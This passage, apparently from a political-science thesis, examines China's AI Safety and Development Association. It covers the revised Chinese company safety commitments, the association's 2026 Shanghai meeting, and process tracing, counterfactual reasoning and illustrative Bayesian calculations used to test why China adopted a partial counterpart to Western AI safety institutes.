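The plenary also produced the association's most concrete document, a revision of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry with CAICT as its secretariat, organised the original commitments.

The idea for the Chinese commitments came from abroad. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to identify dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model reached them. The organisers approached Chinese companies, but only Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, signed at the summit. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed around the time of the Paris summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that the Chinese commitments sometimes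 used the same wording as Seoul's, and concluded that the drafters had probably worked from the earlier text. Singer sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea before moving closer to the international one.

The Chinese version leaves out the central element of the Seoul commitments, a threshold that triggers consequences when crossed. It has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and on precautions when companies release open-source models. Singer suggests that officials may have considered red lines too restrictive when they wanted to show companies that they welcomed AI.

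In July 2025, representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID presented a revised text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The association's members launched it in their own name, and according to the text, CAICT leads the work. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a repost on a Chinese cybersecurity site, contains CAICT's announcement and the full text.

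The first five commitments stayed the same. Companies still promise to appoint safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure and tell the public about a model's limitations. The sixth, on frontier research, now includes preventing misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not define. According to Concordia AI, the drafters also removed its references to AI agents and robots. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation and training people to use AI.

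The details leave companies a lot of room. Under the first commitment, a company sets its own "realistic" baselines for risk, and nothing obliges it to stop if a model goes beyond them. Under the second, companies are to pay particular attention to how large models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could follow it carefully and never check whether its model helps people make weapons. In Paris, the association had called for early-warning thresholds, at least in English, but the document its members issued five months later has none.

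#### Who signed, and who dropped out

Accounts differ on which companies signed. AI Frontiers reported that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were absent from the second round. Concordia AI checked the new website that CAICT and the alliance set up and found that five companies had joined the original 17, which would mean that DeepSeek was still on the list. The five were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecommunications company ZTE.

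Both accounts may be correct if they refer to different lists. The July text has no company signatures, and the association members that issued it are universities, laboratories and think tanks. The companies may therefore have signed the 2024 commitments, while few or none had yet signed the revision. DeepSeek's absence from a new list would then mean much less than a withdrawal, and there is no evidence that it renounced its original signature. In February 2026, the *China Daily* report *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) still counted 17 companies and credited the alliance with the commitments.

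#### Whether companies keep the promises

Outsiders have little information about whether companies keep the commitments. The website set up by CAICT and the alliance had 43 short descriptions of how companies carry out the first six, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and not detailed enough to show what any one company does. The commitments contain no penalties, and no independent body checks compliance.

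The record on the Seoul commitments is clearer and worse. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed them had fulfilled them by autumn 2025. Compliance was uneven elsewhere too. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) compared leading developers and found that all five Western companies had published safety frameworks, but that it was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), observers who visited Shanghai that year thought Chinese laboratories treated safety mainly as complying with rules.

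Voluntary promises organised by the alliance may still matter, because regulators have used its work before. Its working groups drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to them. If this happens again, it will probably be through CAICT and the industry ministry, which did not need the association the first time. The alliance has since organised separate commitments on AI agent safety, which 13 companies signed, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

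### The closed-door meeting of July 2026

The association's latest known event was a closed-door discussion it organised on 18 July 2026, during that year's World AI Conference. The discussion covered frontier AI and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. It had four co-hosts, three of them parts of Tsinghua University.

More than 70 people attended, according to Tsinghua AIIG, including members of conference delegations from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. The organisers did not name the foreign participants or their employers, so the list of countries does not show whether any government sent its safety institute.

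The programme was more technical than the one in Paris. Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", and argued that shared standards and reproducible tests would build trust. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and his Tsinghua colleague Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety practices are.

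The discussion afterwards covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the proper role of AI safety institutions. Mutual recognition would mean that countries accept each other's tests, which would be a significant achievement between China and any Western government. The organisers reported no agreement on it, no joint test and no published statement.

They said the association would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", which sounds like the start of a research role. But the evaluation work the speakers described belonged to Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the organisers announced no team or money for the association. No later announcement of staff, a budget or a testing role is known.

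### A working channel or a nameplate

Singer and colleagues make the best case that the association is useful. Before February 2025, foreign institutes had no obvious Chinese organisation to contact, and even a body without staff can provide what they call a "docking point". The members also gain influence, because they can now present their concerns as China's contribution to an international discussion. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest's survey, calling the association China's official counterpart. At the July 2026 meeting, foreign delegates privately discussed evaluation methods, which is roughly what a working channel would look like.

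The argument that the association is little more than a name is that individual institutions do the work. CAICT leads the commitments, Tsinghua provides the address and most of the speakers, and the members that test models do so under their own names. Foreign institutes had also found Chinese partners without the association. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the British institute had contacts with Chinese organisations before the launch.

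Prominent members still reach foreigners by other routes. Xue and Zeng appeared on a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that supports international cooperation on AI. The memo dates the association's founding four months too late, to June 2025, which suggests the association is not well known even among foreigners who want it to succeed. Governments can also talk directly, as the American and Chinese leaders agreed to do in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

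The evidence so far suggests that within China the association exists in name only for most purposes. It has a better claim to be a channel for contact abroad, because it gathered foreign experts in Shanghai two years running and put safety on the main programme in 2025. It is harder to say what the two sides have exchanged. A joint test with a foreign safety institute, like those members of the international network have run with each other, would be good evidence that the channel works, but the association has not announced one.

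## How one country's choice can test theories of policy spread

The Chinese case has three main explanations. Attending the AI summits may have led China to copy the institutes, geopolitics may have kept it from founding a proper one, or its existing agencies may have left no role for one. Before testing these explanations, we need to decide whether China adopted the institute model. Observers mostly agree on what China did but disagree about whether it counts as adoption.

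### Three ways to score the outcome

If adoption means founding a new government agency, China does not count as an adopter. Of the features that Araujo and colleagues found in the first institutes, the association clearly shares only a lack of regulatory powers, which is true of most organisations. When the association launched, DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a formal government office.

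Requiring a new agency is a strict standard for adoption. If China is a non-adopter by that standard, Singapore probably is too, although it used an existing research centre and still got a seat in the international network.

China is an adopter if adoption means declaring a national counterpart to the institutes. The association said on its website that it was "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions" abroad. By autumn 2025, AI Frontiers counted China among the few jurisdictions with a dedicated AI safety institute.

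This standard is weak because a declaration is easy to make. Some analysts had already described Zeng Yi's Chinese AI Safety Network of June 2024 as equivalent to an institute, although Araujo and colleagues did not count it. The clearest difference between the network and the association is that an official has confirmed the government's support for the association. Requiring such confirmation would move the date of China's adoption from February to July 2025.

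A third way is to score each of an institute's three functions separately. In the table, a body gets one point for each function it clearly performs, half a point for partial performance and zero otherwise. The scores are rough judgments.

| Function | The association itself | Other Chinese bodies, including its members |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including model testing | 0: no tests or research teams of its own | 1: CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory test models |
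| Standards | ½: its members issued voluntary company commitments | 1: the committee TC260 drafts AI standards |
| International cooperation | 1: it meets foreign experts as China's counterpart body | ½: Tsinghua and BAAI hold dialogues, without a national mandate |
| Total | 1½ out of 3 | 2½ out of 3 |

By this count, the association is a partial adopter. Giving testing more weight lowers its score, and is reasonable because testing was central to the first institutes' work. Counting research twice would give the association 1½ points out of 4.

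The right-hand column shows a problem with scoring the whole country in this way. IAPS had matched all three functions to existing Chinese organisations before the association launched, so China would have scored well in November 2024, even though Elmgren and Guest reported then that it had not designated a national institute. A whole-country score mostly measures how much safety work China does, so the association's own score is a better measure of adoption.

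These results have not clearly changed since the launch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026), an analysis of the planned talks between the two governments on AI safety, concluded that Beijing still lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. It listed the association alongside eight state bodies with an interest in the subject, including the internet regulator, the foreign ministry and the military.

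The standard people use also affects the question they ask. Those who look for a new agency tend to ask why China refused to found one, although no record of a refusal exists, while those who go by the declaration ask why it took so long.

### The four facts

It is safer to start from what happened than from a verdict on adoption. Any explanation has to account for four facts:

1. China founded no new government agency to test advanced AI.
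2. It nevertheless produced a body that presents itself as the national counterpart to the foreign institutes.
3. That body launched only in February 2025, fifteen months after the British and American institutes.
4. The body faces outward and tests no models itself.

The first two facts are harder to explain together than separately. Simple indifference to AI safety would explain why China has no government agency but not why it created a counterpart, while simple imitation would explain the counterpart but not the missing agency.

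Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, points out that explaining an event also means explaining why it happened rather than something else. China could instead have built an agency like the British one, given the title to CAICT or the Beijing institute, set up a network that tested models for the government, or done nothing. An explanation may account for why China didn't take one of these options but not why it didn't take another. For example, fear of exclusion from the international network might explain why China did not rush to found an agency, but not why it chose a network of eight organisations over renaming one of them.

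China's lack of a government AI safety institute and the association's claim to be a counterpart to those abroad are both well documented. The launch date is certain, but officials may have settled on a network as early as September 2024, when its Chinese name was already in circulation. That would shorten the delay that needs explaining to ten months. The association has no testing role, but that could change, since its organisers said in July 2026 that it would continue research on evaluation.

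### What a missing agency can refute

A country that did not adopt a policy can refute some claims about how policies spread, but not others. One clear exception is enough to refute the claim that attending the AI summits is sufficient to make a government found an institute. China attended the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and founded no agency, so the claim is false if adoption means founding an agency.

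China's choice does not refute the claim that attending a summit makes a country more likely to found a government AI safety institute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 20 countries at a summit founded an institute and only 2 of 20 absent countries did. The rate would be six times as high among the countries that attended, even though 8 of them founded no institute. China could be one of those 8. To test this claim, we would have to compare the two rates, and China is only one of the countries counted in one of them.

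Scholars of revolution have had a similar debate. Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats help cause social revolutions, and Barbara Geddes criticised this claim. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon argues that Geddes's criticism works if Skocpol meant that a threat always leads to revolution, but he finds that Geddes's own data support the claim that a threat makes revolution more probable.

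Whether China is an exception depends on whether the association counts as an institute. If it does, China is not evidence that attendance alone is not enough to lead a government to create one. It is, however, evidence against the claim that governments set up a counterpart only once they have a place in the international network, because China set one up without being in the network.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

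The Chinese case cannot show how often something happens, so most of the evidence has to come from inside it. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means looking for evidence that bears on which explanation of an event is right. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) builds on categories that Stephen Van Evera set out in 1997 and sorts such evidence into four tests, two of which are especially useful here.

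An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not show that it is right. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing weakens it only a little. A third test covers weak evidence that can neither confirm an explanation nor rule it out. A fourth covers evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out all the others, which is rare in social science.

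Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer named Straker is killed. A suspect called Simpson passes one hoop test because he carried a stick that could have been the murder weapon, but plenty of innocent people carry sticks. Someone also drugged the stable boy by putting opium in his curried mutton. A maid had brought the dish from Straker's household, so the plot must have started there. That is a smoking gun for this step, but not for the murder itself.

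For the Chinese case, the tests might look like this:

| Explanation | Hoop: this must be true | Smoking gun: this would nearly settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Summits | Serious Chinese interest in an institute began after Bletchley | A planning document that gives a summit as the reason for founding the association |
| Geopolitics | Officials expected exclusion or hostility before they chose the association's form | A record of an official rejecting a government institute because the network would not admit it |
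| Domestic fit | Chinese agencies already did much of an institute's work before February 2025 | A ministry's written objection that a new institute would take over its work |

No document of the kind listed in the right-hand column is public. The hoop tests are easier to check, but they are so easy to pass that two or three explanations could pass at once.

Deciding which test a piece of evidence provides also takes judgment. Simpson was a timid man, and the killer had struck a savage blow. If timid men never strike such blows, Simpson fails a hoop test and is innocent. If they seldom do, his timidity is only weak evidence of his innocence. A proposal for a Chinese institute from before November 2023 would likewise rule out the summits as the original source of the idea, but the summits could still have affected what officials later did with it.

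### Changing one thing in the past

Saying that something caused an outcome usually implies that the outcome would probably have been different without it. Fearon argues that a researcher with only one case has to make this comparison explicitly. He uses the standard formula for degrees of freedom, which is the number of cases minus the number of possible causes minus one. One country and three possible causes give 1 − 3 − 1 = −3, and a positive number would require at least five countries. With China alone, the only extra cases available are counterfactuals, which are imagined versions of history in which one of the causes was missing.

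Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up rules for judging counterfactuals in the 1990s, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) revised and extended them. Three of these rules matter most for the Chinese case.

A useful counterfactual starts from something that could easily have gone differently. The British decision to invite China to Bletchley is a good candidate because it was controversial at the time, according to Singer and colleagues. A world in which China and the United States are not rivals is a poor one because it would require decades of different history, which might also have made the AI industry and the summits unrecognizable.

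The imagined change must be compatible with everything else the argument takes for granted, a condition philosophers call cotenability. Fearon's example is the theory that European leaders' faith in striking first helped cause the First World War. Van Evera imagined the summer of 1914 without that faith and concluded that a wider war would have been very improbable. Scott Sagan replied that leaders who believed in defence would have been less able to protect their allies, which could have led to war by another route. Van Evera therefore could not remove that one belief and keep the rest of 1914 the same. Fearon expects small causes, such as particular decisions, to meet this condition more often than large ones.

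An imagined change can be a useful test even if it could never have happened, as long as it wouldn't have brought other changes that affect the result. Suppose the governments meeting in Seoul had offered China a place in their network. An American government willing to agree to this would probably have been friendlier to China in other ways too, and any of those might have changed what Beijing did. That is a better objection to the example than saying the United States would never have agreed.

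A counterfactual claim should state what we would observe if it were true. "China would have been less interested in AI safety" is too vague to test, but "Without an invitation to Bletchley, China would have announced no counterpart by February 2025" gives a date and a definite outcome. Levy warns against adding too much detail, since each addition makes the whole scenario less probable. He also prefers short time spans, because other events have more chances to intervene over longer ones.

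Levy adds a check for events that could bring history back to its original course. In 1965 an attack on an American base at Pleiku helped trigger the escalation of the Vietnam War, but the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Chinese scientists also had contact with Western concerns about AI outside the summit, and some of the most prominent signed an open letter on AI risk with Western colleagues in Oxford in October 2023, before the summit. If China had not been invited, it might still have heard about the institutes a few months later and done much the same thing.

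Ranking the causes is harder. To show that geopolitical rivalry mattered more than existing agencies, Fearon's method requires at least two imaginary cases, one where the rivalry exists but China has no agencies able to test AI, and another where China has the agencies but no rivalry. Both cases are so far from actual history that a confident ranking of the two causes is suspect.

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, found many of the proposed criteria for judging counterfactuals unrealistic and too restrictive, and offered eight of his own. He also thinks factual and counterfactual arguments differ less than people suppose, since both depend on assumptions, logic and evidence. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat counterfactuals about China as arguments that evidence can weaken.

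### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence that fits several explanations to different degrees. We start with a probability for each explanation, called the prior. We then ask how likely we would be to see the evidence if that explanation were true, which is the likelihood. The updated probability, or posterior, is:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the explanations)

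The numbers in this example are illustrative. We assume for now that exactly one of the three factors was decisive, and we give each a prior probability of 1/3. The evidence is the fourth fact, that the body is outward-facing and has no testing powers.

If China had mainly been copying what it saw at the summits, we would expect it to have included testing, so the likelihood of the evidence is low, at 0.3. If its main concern was access to international discussions, we would expect a body made for representation, so the likelihood is 0.6. If existing agencies decided the outcome, they would have kept the testing for themselves. That fits the evidence well but does not explain why anyone created an outward-facing body, so the likelihood is 0.5.

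| Decisive factor | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.21 |
| Geopolitics | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.43 |
| Domestic fit | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.36 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.467 | 1 |

Geopolitics is the most likely explanation, but its probability is only 0.43, so it is still more likely than not that something else was decisive. Its lead over domestic fit comes entirely from the difference between two guesses, 0.6 and 0.5. Someone who swapped them would rank domestic fit above geopolitics and would be hard to prove wrong.

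The posteriors also depend on the priors. A China specialist who thinks domestic institutions usually decide such things might give domestic fit a prior of 0.5 and the other two explanations 0.25 each. With the same likelihoods, the posteriors would be 0.16 for the summits, 0.32 for geopolitics and 0.53 for domestic fit.

Evidence that is equally likely under every explanation does not change their probabilities. If three explanations start at 1/3 each and the evidence has a likelihood of 0.5 under all of them, each product is 0.167, the products sum to 0.5, and each posterior is again 1/3. The same is true for likelihoods of 0.9 or 0.01, because the common number cancels out. Even a striking, well-documented fact can therefore be useless for choosing between explanations. Fu Ying's statement in Paris that China already had an equivalent of an institute may be such a fact, since a Chinese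 representative would probably have said it whichever factor was decisive.

We could also easily count the same evidence twice. The first fact, that China founded no agency, overlaps heavily with the fourth, that the body it has does no testing. If we treated them as separate evidence and applied the same likelihoods again, the probability of the geopolitical explanation would rise from 0.43 to 0.51 even though we had learned nothing new.

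The calculation also shows why a smoking gun is so valuable. Suppose researchers look for a record of an official rejecting an institute because the network would not admit it, and the chance of finding one is 0.10 if geopolitics was decisive and 0.01 if either of the other factors was. Starting again from equal priors, finding the record would raise the probability that geopolitics was decisive from 0.33 to 0.83, while failing to find it would lower that probability only to 0.31.

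### Objections to the method

The assumption that one factor was decisive may be wrong. The summits might have supplied the idea of an institute while existing agencies kept control of testing, so different factors would explain different facts. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorsed Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. The test can allow for this by adding a fourth possibility, that no single factor was decisive. If all four have a prior of 0.25 and the new one has a likelihood of 0.6, the updated probabilities are 0.30 for both the new possibility and geopolitics, 0.25 for domestic fit and 0.15 for the summits. But a combination of causes can be made to fit almost anything. Fearon describes a habit of "loading up" explanations with several factors that were all present, after which nobody can tell which of them mattered. Anyone who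 says that all three factors worked together should therefore say what each one contributed and what would have happened without it.

Beijing's deliberations are closed, so outsiders can see the result and some of the public campaigning that came before it, but hardly any of the reasoning. Hoop tests are therefore more useful here than smoking-gun tests, because they often depend on dates and public events. The absence of incriminating documents is also only weak evidence against a theory. Officials who rejected an institute for fear of embarrassment, for example, would have had good reason not to publish the fact.

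People chose to study China's case because it is unusual. Researchers who work with large samples object to picking cases by their outcome, since this hides how often the same causes lead to a different result. Fearon partly defends the practice by arguing that a case study can compare what happened with what else could have happened. He says this makes sense of the practice without justifying it. Even a true explanation of China's association may therefore be of little use for predicting what, say, Brazil or Indonesia will do.

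Knowing the outcome also creates bias. Levy notes that people assign an event a higher probability after learning that it occurred. The likelihoods in the example have this weakness, because nobody would have thought to estimate the chance of an outward-facing body without testing powers before one existed. The 2024 forecasts by Sheehan and by Elmgren and Guest are a partial check. Neither singled out a body that would do no testing, so even a likelihood of 0.5 or 0.6 for that feature may be too high.

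## Did attending the summits lead China to copy the institutes?

Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley in front of delegations from 26 other countries and the European Union. According to the summit explanation, those delegations went home knowing what an institute was. When they met again in Seoul six months later, more governments had one, and not having one was starting to look awkward. A government that wanted to catch up would naturally announce its own institute at the next summit or just before it.

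Some evidence supports each of these steps. Between Bletchley and Seoul, Japan and Singapore set up institutes and the EU opened an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government, supports participants' efforts "to create or expand" such institutes, so a government without one could feel that others expected it to act.

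The pressure to found an institute was most visible in India. In an analysis for Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that having one would keep India involved in the international discussions, including at the coming summit in France. India announced its institute in January 2025, a few weeks before that summit.

If the same process was at work in China, we would expect four things:

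- Chinese interest in an institute began after November 2023.
- China moved about as fast as the other governments that attended.
- The Chinese body appeared at a summit or shortly before one.
- It resembled the institutes on show at the summits, with testing at the centre of its work.

The first and third predictions came true. The earliest known sign of interest dates from June 2024, and the association launched in Paris on the second day of the summit. The fourth did not, because the association does no testing. The second is harder to judge, because it depends on which other governments we compare China with.

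### China at four summits

China attended all four summits, but at very different levels of seniority.

| Summit | Who represented China | What the Chinese government signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Officials, academics and company representatives | None of the summit's statements |
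| Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, as Xi Jinping's special representative | Final statement |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | New Delhi Declaration |

Wu spoke in the opening plenary at Bletchley. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that the Chinese delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier, and asked for more representation of developing countries. The report does not mention the British or American institute. Zhang referred to the same initiative in Paris, and Chen presented it in New Delhi. Chinese officials may also have been learning, but they evidently saw the summits as a place to win support for a plan they already had.

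The Seoul summit fits poorly with the summit explanation. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in person and joined the discussions on AI safety. But 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement without China. Brazil and Ireland were the only other Bletchley signatories that did not sign it. China was also not in the smaller group that signed the statement on cooperation between institutes. It is unclear whether China declined to sign these texts or never had the chance.

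China attended the Seoul summit, where the expectation to have a safety institute was most explicit, but did not formally accept that expectation. The Seoul texts endorsed safety institutes by name. The Bletchley Declaration refers only to "relevant public sector capability" and a network of scientific research, and the New Delhi text, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), does not mention safety institutes. Concordia AI read the Paris statement as mainly a case for AI development.

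China sent its most senior summit delegation to Paris. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported that China and around 60 others signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain did not. Those two countries had founded the first two institutes.

China's representation returned to vice-minister level at the New Delhi summit. The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration this time, and 91 countries and organisations had done so by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". Researchers from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that helped to organise the Paris launch, did attend, but the institute's account of their work there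 (I-AIIG, 2026) doesn't mention the association. This is a small piece of evidence that the association wasn't made for summits, since an organisation made for that purpose should have had something to do in New Delhi.

Chinese companies also responded to the timing of the summits. Zhipu agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, as MLex (2025) reported. Signatories were supposed to share their safety frameworks before Paris, so the two companies joined just before that deadline. Geopolitechs noted that the organisers added the names to the website without an announcement.

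### Counting the governments that adopted the model

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a year later, according to its mission statement (2024). All ten are on the Bletchley list of attendees.

But attending was clearly not enough, since 19 of the 29 did not become founding members. They include China, Brazil, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

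Nine of the network's ten founding members had signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The tenth was Kenya, and Germany and Italy were the only two of the eleven signatories that did not become founding members.

| Group | Governments | Founding members of the network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bletchley signatories | 29 | 10 | 34% |
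| The same, without the UK and US | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Signed the Seoul statement on institutes | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Signed at Bletchley but not the Seoul statement | 18 | 1 | 6% |

The second row leaves out Britain and the United States because they announced their own institutes at a summit, so they cannot have got the idea there.

Signing the Seoul statement was probably more often a result of adopting the institute model than a cause of it. The statement praises work already under way "to create or expand" institutes, and several signatories had them by then.

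The 34 percent could be too low or too high. Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain could leave the work to the EU's AI Office, and without them the share rises to 10 of 24, or 42 percent. But countries could join the network without creating a new institute, since its members included existing "government mandated offices". Singapore's Digital Trust Centre dates from June 2022, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The summits therefore can't have led Singapore to create it, though they may well have led Singapore to give it a new title.

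Comparing governments that attended with those that didn't doesn't settle the question either. Every founding member was on the Bletchley guest list, but Britain invited governments that were already important in AI or could speak for a region, and some of those would probably have founded institutes without a summit.

India and China were among the 18 governments that signed at Bletchley but not the Seoul statement, and neither was in the international network of institutes at its launch. Both presented a national counterpart to the institutes in the first six weeks of 2025, and both built it as a network of existing organisations. The two governments have little else in common on AI, so the Paris summit is the obvious candidate to explain the shared timing. It explains the shared form less well, because the Chinese name with "network" in it was already in use in September 2024.

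This makes China a late adopter among the attendees, if it is an adopter at all. Most of them had not founded an institute or equivalent by February 2025, so a delay of fifteen months is not very unusual, except for a country with so many capable AI companies.

### The scientists had their own contacts

Official delegations were only one way for the idea to reach China. Chinese scientists had been discussing extreme risks with foreign colleagues before any government held a summit on them.

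According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese technical experts have been concerned about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and company executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The open letter from Oxford followed in October and called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helps to convene. In May 2024, Yao, Xue and others published an article in the journal *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI systems.

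The most formal of these contacts is the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel for the first edition, published in January 2025, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. For the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. China also nominated a member of that edition's expert panel, as did every other Bletchley signatory except the United States.

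Yao, Xue and Zeng later helped to build the association. Singer and colleagues see this as an example of how concerns about frontier AI spread into China through experts who adapted them to domestic priorities, without a formal international institution having to impose them. They argue that foreigners who want to engage China on AI safety may do better to support this process than to concentrate on formal agreements.

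The dates partly support this. Chinese experts were worried about losing control of AI well before Bletchley, and the 2021 ethical norms already called for keeping it under human control. But for several years their concern led to papers, principles and signed statements, and no known proposal for an institute. The proposals came in mid-2024, after Britain and the United States had founded their institutes, so experts brought the idea into China, but it originated with those two governments.

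"Without formal institutions" is also right only in the narrow sense that no treaty or international organisation required China to do anything. The summits were formal meetings of governments that ended in signed declarations. Singer and colleagues trace the association's international origins to Bletchley, and it launched at an official side event in Paris, so much of the account depends on those meetings.

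Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and much less because it shared the scientists' fears. If so, the experts supplied the people and the plan, but officials agreed mainly for other reasons.

These fears seem to have spread since then. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a common term for a likely but neglected danger. The official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring and early warning systems. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, according to Ma and Zhang's *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026).

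None of this is good evidence of influence through the association. The demand for human control goes back to the 2021 norms from Xue's committee, so it may well reflect expert influence, but that influence would have been domestic and two years before Bletchley. Monitoring and early warning also follow from the party's Third Plenum decision. And CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (September 2026) reported that Chinese policymakers still largely regarded AI as powerful but governable, which is quite different from Yao's talk of a new species.

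Like summit attendance, having worried scientists with foreign contacts is evidently not enough to lead a country to set up a safety institute. More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated members of the report's panel, and most of those governments have no institute. But China's scientists were unusually well placed to influence policy, since Xi has publicly praised Yao and Xue advises the State Council.

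Singer and Ng both helped write the report's second edition. Singer therefore has a close view of the experts whose influence the thesis describes, but might also see that influence as larger than ministry officials would.

The two channels overlap, so it is difficult to tell how much influence each had. According to DigiChina, a vice minister led a delegation of academics to Bletchley. In New Delhi, Wang Jingyu of I-AIIG travelled with the Chinese delegation and also joined a dialogue on frontier AI safety that the Brookings Institution co-hosted. Liang Zheng, I-AIIG's vice dean, contributed recommendations on the summit's final documents. The question of whether Liang was there as an expert or as part of the Chinese delegation may not have a useful answer.

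### What the Chinese version kept and dropped

The association that Yao, Xue and the others created had no testers, so it was not a copy of the institutes. It is closer to what the political scientist Amitav Acharya in 2004 called norm localisation, in which local actors take up a foreign idea, drop the parts that clash with existing beliefs and practices, and join the rest to something their own society already accepts. Acharya's cases came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its members adapted the idea of cooperative security to their own habits of informal consultation, but resisted humanitarian intervention because it conflicted with their rule against interfering in one another's affairs.

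Localisation differs from imitation because local actors choose what to adopt for their own purposes. Acharya expected it to work best where respected insiders promote the idea and the idea can strengthen existing institutions.

The association fits this description well. Its founders kept the role of national counterpart and the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. They dropped the testing team and added development, which matches Xi's formula of balancing development and security. They also added help for developing countries, which Wu had already raised at Bletchley. The promoters were respected insiders, and the association gave their universities and institutes more standing without taking anything away from them.

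The company commitments are an even clearer case because the two texts can be compared. Three Chinese firms signed the Seoul text and 17 signed the domestic one, which left out the thresholds. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed only the Chinese version. But when CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 2025 on what they had done, it still referred them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk.

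Localisation is a weak explanation because it fits too many outcomes. If China had built a testing agency and left the diplomacy to its foreign ministry, that could have counted as localisation too. The concept describes how the idea changed when it reached China, but it can't be used to predict which parts China would keep. For that we need to know which Chinese bodies stood to gain or lose from each part.

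Localisation would be a weak explanation if officials had designed the association without the internationally connected experts, because there would have been no local promoters to do the adapting. It would also be weak if the association had ignored its foreign counterparts, because there would have been nothing foreign to localise. Neither seems to be the case, although nobody outside the government knows how much of the design came from officials.

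### How well the summits explain the four facts

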